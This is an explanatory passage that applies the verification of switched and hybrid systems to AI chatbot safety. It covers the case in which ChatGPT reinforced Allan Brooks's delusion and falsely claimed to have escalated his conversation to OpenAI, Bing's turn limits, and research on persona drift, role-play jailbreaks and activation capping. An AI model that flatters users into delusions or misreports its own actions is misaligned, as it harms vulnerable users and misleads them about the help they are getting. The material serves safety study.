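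The solution also shows which inputs keep the aircraft safe at the edge of the safe set. The autopilot can fly for comfort or economy elsewhere in the set, so a safety controller based on this method would intervene only near the edge.

Bayen and colleagues point out that the calculation covers starting conditions that lie between those tested in a set of simulated landings. But a computer solves the equation only approximately, on a grid of points. The approximation approaches the true answer as the grid gets finer, which is a weaker guarantee than a strict bound on the error for the grid they used.

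### From landing to go-around

In 2002 the researchers calculated one safe set for landing and one for going around. From any state in both sets, the pilot can safely do either. The 2008 version is more realistic because the pilot can raise the flaps and landing gear at different times and in different orders, as real pilots do. Since nobody can guarantee what a pilot will do, Oishi and colleagues split the model into five parts at the points where the pilot acts. They calculated a safe set for each part and compared the sets wherever a pilot action connects them. A rough calculation took less than an hour, and a fine one took up to a day.

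The analysis found states from which the aircraft can land safely but can't safely go around by the standard procedure. A designer can't forbid this region of states, because the aircraft needs to pass through it to land. The pilot therefore has to know when the aircraft has entered it.

The 2002 model assumed the flaps move at the same moment as the go-around lever. When the researchers let the pilot keep Flaps-30 until the aircraft had gained speed, it could go around safely from a considerably larger region. This fits the speed limits in the table, since the aircraft at 60 metres per second is too slow only once the flaps have moved.

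These results depend on several simplifications. The 2008 model has no gusts or other continuous disturbances, although severe wind shear is one reason the researchers give for going around. They also assumed that an aircraft climbing through 20 metres within its limits would reach its target altitude safely. Bayen and colleagues assumed that the autopilot can set the angle of attack directly, whereas a pilot changes it by moving the elevator. They made this simplification because a more realistic model needed more computing power than they had. The safe region for a real aircraft in gusty weather could be smaller.

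### What the display has to show

Suppose the display shows "Flare" from the start of the manoeuvre until touchdown. Moving the lever at one moment leads to a safe climb, but moving it two seconds later leaves the aircraft too slow. The pilot cannot predict the result from the display, so the flare mode contains a hidden mode.

To look for such faults systematically, Oishi and colleagues converted the hybrid automaton into a finite machine. Around the go-around decision, they divided each flight mode into nine regions, according to whether the aircraft was inside, on the edge of or outside the landing and go-around safe sets. Each region became one state. They described the display as a second finite machine and ran the two together, looking for three kinds of fault:

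- an error state, in which the display and the aircraft belong to different classes, for example when the display indicates a safe mode and the aircraft is in an unsafe one;
- a blocking state, in which the aircraft can make a change that has no counterpart on the display;
- an augmented state, in which the display indicates a change that the aircraft can't make.

This method compares the aircraft with what the pilot can see, whereas Rushby's search compared the autopilot with what a pilot might believe. The analyst therefore doesn't need to write down any beliefs, but must assume that the pilot takes in everything on the display. Oishi and colleagues state this assumption openly, and Boeing's research on missed mode changes makes it doubtful.

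The 2008 model produced a finite machine with 111 states, far too many to show a pilot. The researchers merged the states that a pilot doesn't need to tell apart and used the result to propose a display of the recommended actions in each mode. They also tested the method in a commercial flight simulator and report that it correctly predicted problems between pilots and automation, but they describe these tests only briefly.

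The original model also gives the pilot and the autopilot separate controls. In reality they share some, and the pilot can "fight" the autopilot, as happened in the Nagoya crash. In *Reachability-based abstraction for an aircraft landing under shared control*, Matni and Oishi extended the calculation to find the states where this conflict can occur.

### Two safe modes that become unsafe together

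The go-around is dangerous partly because the two modes have different limits. Switching can also be dangerous when every mode has the same limit and each is harmless by itself. A system with two variables and two modes is enough to show it. In each step, the active mode multiplies the state by a matrix:

*A*₁ = [[0, 2], [0, 0]] turns (*x*, *y*) into (2*y*, 0)

*A*₂ = [[0, 0], [2, 0]] turns (*x*, *y*) into (0, 2*x*)

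A state that starts at (1, 0) moves to (0, 0) in one step under *A*₁. Under repeated use of *A*₂, it moves to (0, 2) and then to (0, 0). Either mode alone therefore keeps this state within distance 2 of the origin and brings it to zero within two steps.

If the system instead alternates between the modes, beginning with *A*₂, the state goes from (1, 0) to (0, 2), then (4, 0), then (0, 8). The distances are 2, 4 and 8, and after twenty steps the distance exceeds a million. Each mode doubles one variable and stores the result in the other. Running the same mode again would erase that result, but switching modes doubles it again. An engineer who tested each mode separately, even for a thousand steps, would not see this growth.

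Requiring the system to stay in each mode for at least two steps removes the growth, because applying either *A*₁ or *A*₂ twice in a row gives zero. This minimum stay is called a dwell time. Wherever the system starts, its distance from the origin can at most double before the state becomes zero.

### The dwell-time theorem

Engineers meet this problem when they build several controllers for a machine they understand poorly and let a supervising program choose between them. In continuous time, such a system follows d*x*/d*t* = *A*_σ *x*, where σ is the number of the active mode. Morse had already shown that if every mode is stable on its own, the switched system is stable too, provided it stays in each mode for a long enough fixed minimum time, called the dwell time. In *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time* (1999), Hespanha and Morse proved that the time between switches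 only has to be long enough on average, so the system may occasionally switch faster.

Let *N*(*t*, *s*) be the number of switches between times *s* and *t*. The system has average dwell time τ and chatter bound *N*₀ if, for every such interval,

*N*(*t*, *s*) ≤ *N*₀ + (*t* − *s*)/τ

The chatter bound is an allowance for bursts of rapid switching. The theorem covers any finite collection of modes (and some infinite ones) in which each mode alone decays faster than e^(−λ₀*t*). For any slower rate λ, with 0 ≤ λ < λ₀, there is a finite τ* such that every system with an average dwell time of at least τ* satisfies

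‖*x*(*t*)‖ ≤ *C* e^(−λ(*t* − *s*)) ‖*x*(*s*)‖

where ‖*x*‖ is the distance of the state from the origin. The constant *C* depends on the chatter bound but not on the particular sequence of switches. In words, if every mode calms down when left alone, the whole system calms down too, provided it switches slowly enough on average. When λ is zero the bound only rules out growth, and any positive λ gives actual decay.

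The proof gives each mode its own measure of the state's energy, *E*. Within a mode, the energy falls at a rate of at least 2λ₀. At a switch the state itself doesn't change, but the new mode's measure may give it a higher energy, by a factor of at most μ. After *N* switches, therefore,

*E*(*t*) ≤ μ^*N* e^(−2λ₀(*t* − *s*)) *E*(*s*)

Replacing *N* with its upper limit shows that the decay outweighs the energy added by switching if τ is greater than ln μ / (2λ₀). If a switch can multiply the energy by 4 and λ₀ is 0.1 per second, an average of seven seconds between switches is enough. *Stabilizing switching signals* (2013) describes this as giving the energy that switching injects enough time to dissipate.

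The theorem establishes stability, which doesn't guarantee safety. In the two-matrix example, ten quick alternations take the state to a distance of 1,024 before a longer stay returns it to zero. If any distance beyond 100 is unsafe, this stable system still causes an accident. A safety argument needs a numerical value for *C*, which requires limiting bursts of switching as well as the average rate.

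A forced minimum stay can also do harm. Hespanha and Morse note that with nonlinear systems, keeping the wrong controller active for a fixed time may let the state grow to infinity before the supervisor can replace that controller. They analyse a different rule, hysteresis, under which the supervisor switches only when another controller's error score is better than the current one's by a set margin. The supervisor can then leave a bad controller immediately, but small fluctuations in the scores don't make it switch back and forth.

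### Barrier certificates and the limits of computation

A barrier certificate can prove safety without anyone calculating the reachable set. It is a function *B* of the continuous variables that meets four conditions:

- *B* is zero or negative in every starting state.
- *B* is positive in every unsafe state.
- Wherever *B* equals zero, the flow makes it fall.
- No jump takes the system from a state where *B* is zero or negative to one where it is positive.

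The system then can't cross from the negative side to the positive side, so it never becomes unsafe.

For the thermostat, *B* = *T* − 22.5 works. With the heating off, a room at 22.5 degrees cools by 2.5 degrees per hour. With the heating on, the invariant keeps the temperature from rising above 22, and switching leaves the temperature unchanged. This check takes a few lines and doesn't require solving the flow equations. Finding a suitable function for a complicated system is difficult, and failing to find one doesn't show that the system is unsafe.

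No algorithm can decide, for every hybrid automaton, whether that automaton can reach an unsafe state. A few continuous variables can store numbers of any size, for example by representing *n* as 2^(−*n*), and the jumps can then carry out the steps of any computer program. An algorithm that always answered the reachability question could therefore determine whether any given program will ever stop, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. Particular systems, such as the thermostat, can still be easy to verify.

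The amount of computation required is the more common obstacle in practice. With 100 grid points for each variable, three variables require a million points and ten require 10^20. According to Bayen and colleagues, researchers could handle two variables in the late 1990s and four or five by 2007. Other methods handle more variables by approximating the reachable set, and their proofs remain valid as long as they err only by making the set too large.

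### Verification tools in 2026

Much of the progress since then has come from avoiding unnecessary work. In *Verse*, Li, Braught and colleagues (2026) present a system that translates Python descriptions of cars or drones into hybrid automata, and they prove that each automaton behaves exactly as its description does. In their highway example, a car has three intentions (cruise, switch left, switch right) and four kinds of path, which makes up to twelve combinations. Seven such cars could have nearly 36 million. Verse examines only the combinations that the cars can reach, and it verified a scenario with seven agents and 37 modes in 90 seconds on an ordinary laptop.

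Verse also handles noisy sensors. It checks every reading that the noise could produce and includes a mode change if any of those readings would satisfy the guard for it. On scenarios with many agents, Verse is about ten times faster than JuliaReach, an established tool, but its reachable sets are looser, so it may fail to verify some safe scenarios.

Language models can now do some work that previously required an expert. *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2026) uses OpenAI's GPT-5 to propose proof steps to KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about hybrid systems. KeYmaera X rejects wrong steps, so the model's mistakes can waste time but can't produce a false theorem.

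The five hard problems included a train with air brakes, a chemical reaction and the cooling system of a nuclear plant. KeYmaera X's existing automation solved none of them. The model solved two when it received the full record of its earlier attempts, and all five when it received a summary instead. Each proof took at most eight runs and 24 dollars. A human expert had needed three days for the cooling system. The model also designed verified control rules for four of the five problems.

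One of the problems shows why a proof can succeed where calculation struggles. A forest department has to keep predators and prey above minimum numbers, but it can add animals only at unpredictable intervals of any length. A numerical tool would have to track the populations indefinitely. In a 2025 competition, the task for a related problem covered only 3.64 units of time. GPT-5's proof uses the point at which births and deaths balance. If the department adds enough animals to reach that point, the populations stay there however long the next interval lasts. Because the department can't remove animals, the proof also needs neither population to exceed its balance point. This condition remains true after every round and serves much the same purpose as a barrier certificate.

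### What is missing for an assistant

An AI provider could easily impose a dwell time on the software around its model. If a filter keeps switching a conversation between two models, as in the earlier example, a rule could keep it with the restricted model for at least ten replies. But the dwell-time theorem applies only if each mode tends back towards safe behaviour when left alone. If a conversation becomes less safe the longer it stays in one mode, a minimum stay adds to the danger. Any attempt to calculate a safety bound across conversation modes, such as the one examined in a later section, has to replace three things that the landing study had from the start.

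An AI assistant has no comparable set of flow equations. The provider has the model's weights and can calculate the probability of each possible reply, but the next state of the conversation also depends on what the user writes. The pilot in the landing study could move only a lever, the flaps and the landing gear, whereas a user can type anything. An analyst could treat the user as an opponent who may send any message, much as Kabra and colleagues treat the unpredictable intervals, but the reachable set would then probably include almost everything the model can produce.

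In the landing study, instruments can also measure the aircraft's speed, flight-path angle and altitude, which together with the mode are enough to predict where the modelled aircraft can go next. The full context is enough to predict what an assistant can do next, but it may contain many thousands of words, and reachability calculations become impractical beyond a handful of variables. An analyst therefore needs a few numbers that summarise the conversation well enough to predict its course. Measurements taken inside the language model might provide these, and the sections on persona drift consider how well such measurements predict behaviour.

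Finally, Oishi and colleagues knew exactly which states were unsafe. A touchdown faster than 1.829 metres per second can damage the landing gear, whoever is on board. No comparable number marks when an assistant starts to reinforce a delusion. If a novelist asks for a scene in which a character receives secret messages through the television, the reply should be vivid and convincing. The same reply could be dangerous for someone who believes they are receiving such messages, and the assistant may be unable to tell which of them is asking.

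## A weeks-long ChatGPT conversation that reinforced a delusion

In May 2025, ChatGPT convinced Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old father in Toronto, that he had discovered a new mathematical formula and that the fate of the world was in his hands. Brooks ran a small business and had no history of mental illness. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, later read the whole transcript with Brooks's permission. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025) reports that it runs to more than a million words, longer than the seven Harry Potter books combined.

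### What ChatGPT told Brooks

Brooks began by discussing thought experiments, according to a case summary by Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues for a psychiatry podcast. Over about three weeks, ChatGPT went far beyond mathematics, telling him that he had found critical weaknesses in the internet and that signals from his future self were evidence that he couldn't die. It encouraged him to build a tractor beam and a personal energy shield, and urged him to warn the US National Security Agency.

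Brooks repeatedly asked whether the discovery was real, and ChatGPT reassured him more than fifty times. He was trying to check whether he could trust the assistant, but its answers came from the same conversation as the claims he doubted. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) reports that he finally broke free of the delusion with help from another chatbot, Google's Gemini.

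Brooks then told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know what had happened. ChatGPT replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally right now for review by OpenAI". When he questioned this, it said that his distress had triggered an automatic flag and that it had raised a second manually. A few hours later, it told him that the conversation was marked for human review as a high-severity incident.

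ChatGPT had made all of this up. It can't request a human review, and it can't see whether OpenAI's systems have flagged a conversation. Adler had worked at OpenAI for four years, but he found the claims so convincing that he asked the company whether ChatGPT had gained this ability. OpenAI confirmed that it had not.

A false report like this can do more harm than no report, because it gives the user a reason to stop looking for help. Brooks kept looking and wrote to OpenAI's support team. The first personal reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT called him and what it remembered about him. He asked for the safety or legal team and received general advice about chatbot errors. He wrote again, attaching files of excerpts, and still saw no sign that anyone had read his report.

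### A signal with no effect on the conversation

Adler ran the transcript through a set of classifiers, which are programs that judge whether a message has a certain property, such as flattering the user. OpenAI had developed them with MIT and released them publicly earlier in 2025. The classifiers flagged more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks for "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% for affirming his uniqueness, according to Landymore's *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis*. Landymore adds that OpenAI had not said whether it was using the classifiers itself. Adler told Nolan that the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop".

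The altitude alert that caught the DC-9's unnoticed climb worked because someone had chosen a threshold in advance, connected it to a warning and trained the crew to respond. OpenAI had a way to measure ChatGPT's agreement with Brooks, but the measurement could protect him only if it led to action, such as a suggested break or human review.

Choosing how to respond to an alarm is difficult because few users are in Brooks's position. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of users active in a given week, or 700 in every million, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. If a monitor caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else, it would flag 630 people correctly and nearly 10,000 incorrectly, so about 6% of its alarms would be right. OpenAI can accept that error rate for suggesting a break, but human review would need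 a more accurate monitor.

The percentages for Brooks don't show how accurate these classifiers would be. If they also found unwavering agreement in 80% of ordinary ChatGPT conversations, a rate of 85% would hardly distinguish him from other users. The time he spent talking to ChatGPT might have been a simpler way to distinguish him. Nolan puts the conversation at 300 hours, or about 14 hours a day over three weeks, which a timer could have detected without analysing the messages.

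### What OpenAI acknowledged and changed

Three months after Brooks's conversation, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions" because "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might at first direct someone in crisis to a hotline, but many messages later give an answer that breaks its own rules. This is close to the definition of a mode change, with the length of the conversation as the switch. OpenAI did not say how often this happened or after how many messages.

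ChatGPT already suggested breaks during very long sessions. OpenAI also began passing some sensitive conversations to other models, which a later section examines. In October 2025 it updated its default model, GPT-5, with advice from more than 170 clinicians. An automated test on over 1,000 difficult conversations about mental health rated 92% of the new model's responses as following OpenAI's rules, up from 27% for the previous version.

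OpenAI reported "over 95% reliability" in long conversations, but that test covered requests for instructions on self-harm. The result is weak evidence of how the model would respond to a user like Brooks, who asked for an opinion on his formula. Clinicians also agreed with each other only 71 to 77% of the time on whether a response was desirable, so the line between safe and unsafe responses is less exact than the percentages suggest.

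OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) described training the model to connect warning signs that appear gradually. OpenAI also added short notes that carry safety information from one conversation to another for a limited time. In long conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in cases involving suicide or self-harm and by 16% in cases involving harm to others. These figures don't cover delusions, and they are hard to interpret without the starting rates, since a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%.

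OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, cites the company's own evaluations in describing the model as safer than its predecessor when the danger comes from the broader context and not from an explicit request. Santa Clara University's *About chatbot psychosis* notes Adler's warning that AI companies are more inclined to publish material that reflects well on them.

OpenAI also searches old conversations for misbehaviour. It describes on its alignment blog how it uses AI judges to find conversations in which the user's mood got worse and to assess whether ChatGPT caused the change. These searches can improve later models, but they happen too late to interrupt a conversation. A search for worsening moods might also miss weeks in which a user is thrilled about a discovery.

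### Did the assistant change, or only the user?

ChatGPT may have switched modes at some point in those three weeks, but the transcript also fits a simpler explanation, in which ChatGPT was equally agreeable throughout and Brooks's messages grew more extreme. The same agreeableness that looks harmless when a user is discussing a thought experiment is alarming when the user thinks he can't die.

There is some evidence for this simpler explanation. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now*, Adler writes that ChatGPT had been flattering users and that OpenAI hadn't run the tests that would have revealed it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* that in March 2025, OpenAI's leaders received a wave of emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had. The end of Brooks's conversation also fits, because ChatGPT was still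 telling him what he wanted to hear. It had endorsed the formula while he believed in it, and when he wanted to report the conversation, it claimed to have done so.

An assistant whose behaviour never changes can still draw a user into a delusion. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates a user who starts out undecided between two hypotheses and updates their beliefs by the rules of probability. The chatbot flatters the user at a fixed rate. In 10,000 simulated conversations at each rate, more flattery led to more delusional spirals.

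To see how this can happen, suppose a user thinks an assistant is twice as likely to call a formula important if it is important than if it isn't. Each "yes" then doubles the odds in the user's mind, and ten of them raise even odds to 1,024 to 1. But if the assistant would have said yes either way, its answers are no evidence that the formula is important.

To separate the two explanations, an experimenter has to vary the message and the history independently. Brooks's transcript contains only two of the four combinations:

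| | Short history | Long history |
|---|---|---|
| Mild message | in the transcript | needs an experiment |
| Extreme message | needs an experiment | in the transcript |

If ChatGPT changed modes, it should endorse the same message more often after the long history than after the short one, whereas the history should make no difference if only Brooks changed. The experimenter would need to collect many replies for each combination of message and history, and each message would have to state its claim in full, because "Is it real?" means nothing without the history. Two more histories would help identify the cause. A long conversation about an unrelated subject would test the effect of length alone, and a copy of Brooks's conversation with the assistant's replies replaced by neutral ones would test whether ChatGPT was imitating its earlier replies.

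In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) ran part of this experiment on conversations from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots. They gave a model the real conversation up to one of the user's messages and scored its reply. They took the user's next message from the original transcript, so the model's replies couldn't influence it. To test the effect of history, they included more of the earlier conversation and left the rest unchanged.

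In tests of GPT-5.4, every 100 extra messages raised the rate of delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a delusion, by about 4 percentage points. This increase remained after adjusting for how often earlier assistant messages had shown the same behaviour. Flattery did not clearly change. With 350 extra messages, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. Conversation history therefore affects the reply to an identical message, but the rise is gradual, so there is no obvious point where one mode ends and another begins.

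The choice of model mattered more than 100 extra messages did. With the standard histories of up to 20 messages, GPT-4o showed delusional behaviour in 50.3% of its replies and GPT-5.4 in 15.6%. The original chatbots, mostly GPT-4o, had shown it in 86.2%. Part of that gap arises because Moore and colleagues had chosen conversations that went badly, so almost any rerun would look better. They also suggest that ChatGPT may have used memory or system prompts that their test lacked. A replay of Brooks's messages without these could also understate the delusional behaviour.

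*"AI Psychosis" in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison using an invented user who believes that reality is a computer simulation. According to 404 Media, the researchers gave the same test prompts at the first message, after 50 turns and after all 116. GPT-4o, Grok and Gemini had the least safe results.

Evidence that an assistant's behaviour gets worse during a conversation is weaker if the user's messages change as well. *FIGS* (2026), a test of flattery in conversations with five assistant replies, found 6% of the failures in the first reply and 57 to 63% in the last two, which would contain 40% if failures were spread evenly. The difference could come from the assistant or from what the user has said by then. *AI Psychosis* (2026) found that delusion-related language increased over the conversation in at-risk simulated users, but stayed level or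 fell slightly in a control group.

All of these results are consistent with a strongly agreeable model that gets somewhat worse as the conversation gets longer, while the user's claims also grow. Finding out how much each of these factors contributed in Brooks's case would require replaying his conversation on the version of ChatGPT he used.

### Microsoft's turn limit

Microsoft had dealt with strange behaviour in long conversations two years earlier. In February 2023, a chatbot it was testing in its search engine, Bing, told one user that they weren't happily married and didn't love their spouse. It insisted to another that the year was still 2022, as Engadget's *Microsoft limits Bing conversations to prevent disturbing chatbot responses* recounts. Microsoft said that sessions of 15 or more questions could confuse the model.

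Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* then announced a limit of five turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and one reply. After the fifth turn, users had to start a new topic with an empty context. *Microsoft Is Now Limiting Bing Chat Questions* (Comeau, 2023) reports that Microsoft raised the limits to six and 60 within days.

In the terms of a hybrid automaton, Microsoft added a counter that increases with every turn. When it reaches five, the only permitted jump is to an empty context, which also resets the counter. No session can reach turn 15, so Microsoft could prevent whatever the chatbot would have done there without understanding or detecting the confusion.

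However, the guarantee does not limit what the chatbot does in the first five turns, and the failures in *FIGS* all occur within five replies. A user could also paste a long earlier conversation into the first message, unless messages have a length limit too.

Clearing the context helps most if the conversation history caused the problem. If the assistant is agreeable from the start, the user can return a minute later with the same belief and get the same encouragement. The daily limit would still slow the exchange. At 50 turns a day, Brooks would have had at most 1,050 turns in three weeks, and the conversation would have reached a million words only if each turn averaged about 950.

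Microsoft said that the vast majority of testers found their answers within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. But five turns is ten messages, so the 1% figure doesn't show how many conversations the five-turn limit cut short. The testers were also using a search engine, whereas someone who wants help with a long contract or a faulty program would have to explain the problem again after every fifth reply.

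Carrying a summary into the next session would reduce this drawback, but a summary that presented the user's formula as an important discovery could restart the delusion. Adler suggests gentler prompts that encourage people to end long chats and start new ones. These would barely inconvenience ordinary users, but someone who thinks the world depends on the conversation may well ignore them.

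## Persona drift measured inside three open-weight models

Brooks's transcript shows what ChatGPT wrote but not what happened inside the model, and OpenAI keeps its weights private. Other companies publish theirs, so anyone can run those models and record their internal numbers as they write. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied persona drift in three such models: Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They found a measurement that tracks how closely a model keeps to its assistant character, and a way to keep that measurement from falling too low.

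### Activations and directions

A language model passes text through a series of layers, 64 in Qwen and 80 in Llama. At each token, every layer produces a list of several thousand numbers, called activations, which the next layer uses as its input. The activations depend on all the text so far, and those of the last layer determine the probabilities for the next token.

One can treat such a list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Researchers have found that many properties of a text, such as whether it is flattering, each correspond roughly to a direction in this space. A common way to find the direction is to average the activations from replies that have the property and subtract the average from replies that lack it.

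Suppose a layer had only two numbers, which average (6, 2) when the model answers as an assistant and (2, 2) when it plays another character. The difference is (4, 0), so the direction from role-play to assistant runs along the first number. Scaling it to length 1 gives *v* = (1, 0). If a new reply has activations *h* = (3, 8), its position along this direction, called the projection of *h* onto *v*, is the dot product ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ = 3 × 1 + 8 × 0 = 3. This is closer to the role-play average of 2 than to the assistant average of 6. The projection ignores the second number, although that number may also affect what the model writes.

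A direction might accompany a behaviour without influencing it. To test for influence, researchers add a multiple of *v* to the activations while the model is writing, which they call steering, and check whether the text changes.

### From 275 characters to one axis

Lu and colleagues listed 275 roles, including editor, jester, oracle and ghost. For each role, they used five system prompts telling the model to play it and asked the same 240 questions under each prompt, for a total of 1,200 replies per role. One question was how the model views people who take credit for others' work. An abrasive character should answer this differently from a diplomatic one. The researchers used another language model to classify each reply as playing the role fully, partly or not at all. They then averaged the activations at the model's middle layer to get a vector for each role. They also collected 1,200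 replies from each model in its ordinary character.

To see how the characters differ, the researchers used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of points is most spread out, then the next most, and so on. The first component was very similar in all three models. Characters such as the bard, the ghost and the leviathan were at one end, and the evaluator, the reviewer and the consultant were at the other. The model's ordinary character was almost at the consultant's end of this component, but in the middle on the next nine. The biggest difference between the characters a model can play is therefore roughly how much they resemble an assistant.

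The researchers defined the Assistant Axis by a simple subtraction:

axis = (average activations in the ordinary character) − (average of the fully played role vectors)

This direction is close to the first component. They recommend the subtraction because the first component may mean something else in another model, as it seemed to in Llama 3.1 70B, an earlier version of the Llama model they studied.

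Steering along the axis changed behaviour. When the researchers told Qwen to act as an economist and asked where it came from, it normally answered that Alibaba had developed it. When they steered it away from the assistant end of the axis, it said it was born in São Paulo. Stronger steering often produced mystical, theatrical prose.

Steering the activations the other way, towards the assistant end, made the models harder to misuse. The researchers tested this with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. These jailbreaks told the model to play a character who would help with something harmful. They produced harmful replies 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same questions without a role. The steering made the jailbreaks considerably less successful, and in most cases the model still discussed the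 topic but gave a harmless answer.

The axis seems to exist before a model is trained as an assistant. Lu and colleagues also steered versions of Gemma and Llama that had learned only to continue text. When steered towards the assistant end, these models described themselves more often as therapists or consultants and less often in religious terms. Assistant training may have built on such characters from the original training text.

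### Four kinds of conversation

Lu and colleagues measured drift by having other language models (Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5) play the user in four kinds of conversation: coding, writing, therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. For each kind, they invented five users with twenty topics each, so every pairing of a tested model with a model playing the user produced 100 conversations per kind, each up to 15 turns. The tested model had no system prompt and no instruction to play a role.

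All three models stayed near the assistant end in coding conversations. They mostly stayed there in writing conversations too, although Gemma drifted in some, probably because users asked it to write in a particular voice. The models moved well away from the assistant end in therapy-like and philosophical conversations. Llama drifted most when the subject was whether AI has experiences.

When the researchers grouped the user messages by meaning, they found that the lowest positions came after users accused the model of "performing" its limitations, demanded that it describe what it felt, or disclosed something painful, such as hands that shook too much for a pottery class. Requests for checklists, edits or technical explanations kept the model near the assistant end.

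The published curves are averages over many conversations, so they would fall smoothly even if each model dropped suddenly at a different turn in each conversation. The coding result applies only to short conversations, since *ContextEcho* (2026) found drift in some models during long coding sessions.

### How position relates to harmful replies

A model that sounds less like an assistant isn't necessarily dangerous, so the researchers tested whether the two are linked. They had the models answer a harmless question in one of the 275 roles, recorded their position on the axis, and then asked a harmful question, such as how to carry out a ransomware attack. They followed each of 2,750 different openings with the same 440 harmful questions.

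Openings further from the assistant end were followed by more harmful replies, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. Squared, these correlations mean that position accounts for about 15% to 27% of the variation in harm. The angel and the demon, for example, are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gives more harmful replies.

This experiment resembles the test for a mode described at the start, because the same questions follow different histories. Harmful replies were very rare after histories near the assistant end, so those histories form a useful group. Histories far from that end include both the angel and the demon, so as a group they predict little about the next reply. A monitor could therefore treat a position near the assistant end as reassuring, but a position far from it would only be a reason to look more closely.

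The role instruction was also still in the context when the models received the harmful question. They may simply have kept following it, so the correlation doesn't show that drift without such an instruction would be equally harmful.

Some longer conversations do show harm without one. In one conversation, a user tells Qwen that it is becoming conscious. Qwen hedges at first, but its position falls as the user keeps objecting. When the user mentions that relatives are worried, Qwen replies, "You're touching the edges of something real." In another, Llama gradually claims a special bond with a distressed user and finally endorses the user's wish to leave the world behind. Researchers or other models played the users in ways that might provoke bad replies, so these conversations show that such failures can happen, but not how often they do.

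### The latest message

Lu and colleagues found that the latest user message affects a model's position far more than the falling curves imply. On their own, the curves could suggest that a model slips out of character and stays out.

The researchers used a small separate model to turn each user message into a list of numbers representing its meaning. They then fitted a regression that used these numbers to predict the position of the reply that followed. With 15,000 messages for each tested model, the latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in position (measured by R²), but only 10% of the variation in how far each reply had moved from the previous one.

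An invented example shows why this difference matters. Suppose a model starts at position 10 and receives four messages. The middle column below shows its positions if each message sets a new position regardless of the previous one, and the right-hand column shows them if each message moves the model from its previous position. The changes are in brackets.

| Message | Message sets the position | Message moves the position |
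|---|---|---|
| Emotional disclosure | 4 (−6) | 8 (−2) |
| Emotional disclosure | 4 (0) | 6 (−2) |
| Coding question | 10 (+6) | 7 (+1) |
| Emotional disclosure | 4 (−6) | 5 (−2) |

In the middle column, an emotional disclosure always leads to position 4, but the change can be −6 or 0. In the right-hand column, it always leads to a change of −2, but the position can be 8, 6 or 5. The real models resembled the middle column, because their position was much easier to predict than the change. This suggests that their position mostly depended on the current message, rather than being a persistent internal state that each message shifted a little.

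A model changes mode when it behaves differently on the same input. A calculator that shows 4 for 2 + 2 and 6 for 3 + 3 hasn't changed mode. Likewise, a model that answers a coding question soberly and a confession dramatically may be in the same mode both times. If position depended only on the latest message, the therapy curves would fall because the users' messages had changed, and the model could have been in one mode throughout.

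The regression doesn't prove this, though. The messages came from conversations on all four subjects, and a remark about shaking hands in a pottery class reveals that the conversation is therapy-like. Suppose the earlier part of every therapy-like conversation had moved the model to position 4 and kept it there. The regression could still predict the model's position well from the latest message, because that message would identify the kind of conversation. It would predict changes in position badly, because they would be almost entirely random variation. Lu and colleagues themselves note that each user message depends on the conversation before it.

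A direct test would be to send a model the same coding question on its own and after fourteen turns of emotional disclosure, then compare its positions. One of the researchers' case studies comes close to this. Qwen was given a jailbreak prompt to play an information broker who helps with insider trading, and its position dropped. It dropped further when the user asked about the broker's background, but rose when the user asked for ordinary explanations, such as how a hobby investor should do research. The jailbreak stayed in the context throughout, so these changes support the idea that the latest message matters most.

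After enough explanations, Qwen's position returned to its normal assistant range. The user then asked about getting a fake passport, and Qwen refused in only half of the runs. Since harmful replies are normally very rare near the assistant end, the jailbreak was probably still affecting Qwen's behaviour in a way that didn't show in its position. Moore and colleagues' replays also showed that the conversation history affects how a model replies to an identical message.

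An assistant can therefore have modes that depend on its history, but its position on this axis does not reliably distinguish them. The position can change because the user asked a different kind of question, and it can return to normal while the history still affects the replies.

### Activation capping

If the latest message largely determines the position, starting a new session, as Microsoft required, won't help much when the user sends another emotional message. Lu and colleagues instead intervened at every token. Their method, activation capping, replaces the activations *h* with

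*h* − *v* · min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − τ, 0)

where *v* is the Assistant Axis, scaled to length 1, and τ is the lowest position they allow. Despite the name, the cap is a floor.

With a single number, *v* is 1. If τ is 5 and *h* is 3, then 3 − 5 = −2, which is less than 0, so the formula gives 3 + 2 = 5. If *h* is 7 instead, then 7 − 5 = 2, so the minimum is 0 and *h* stays at 7. In the earlier example with two numbers, the cap would turn (3, 8) into (5, 8), raising only the first number.

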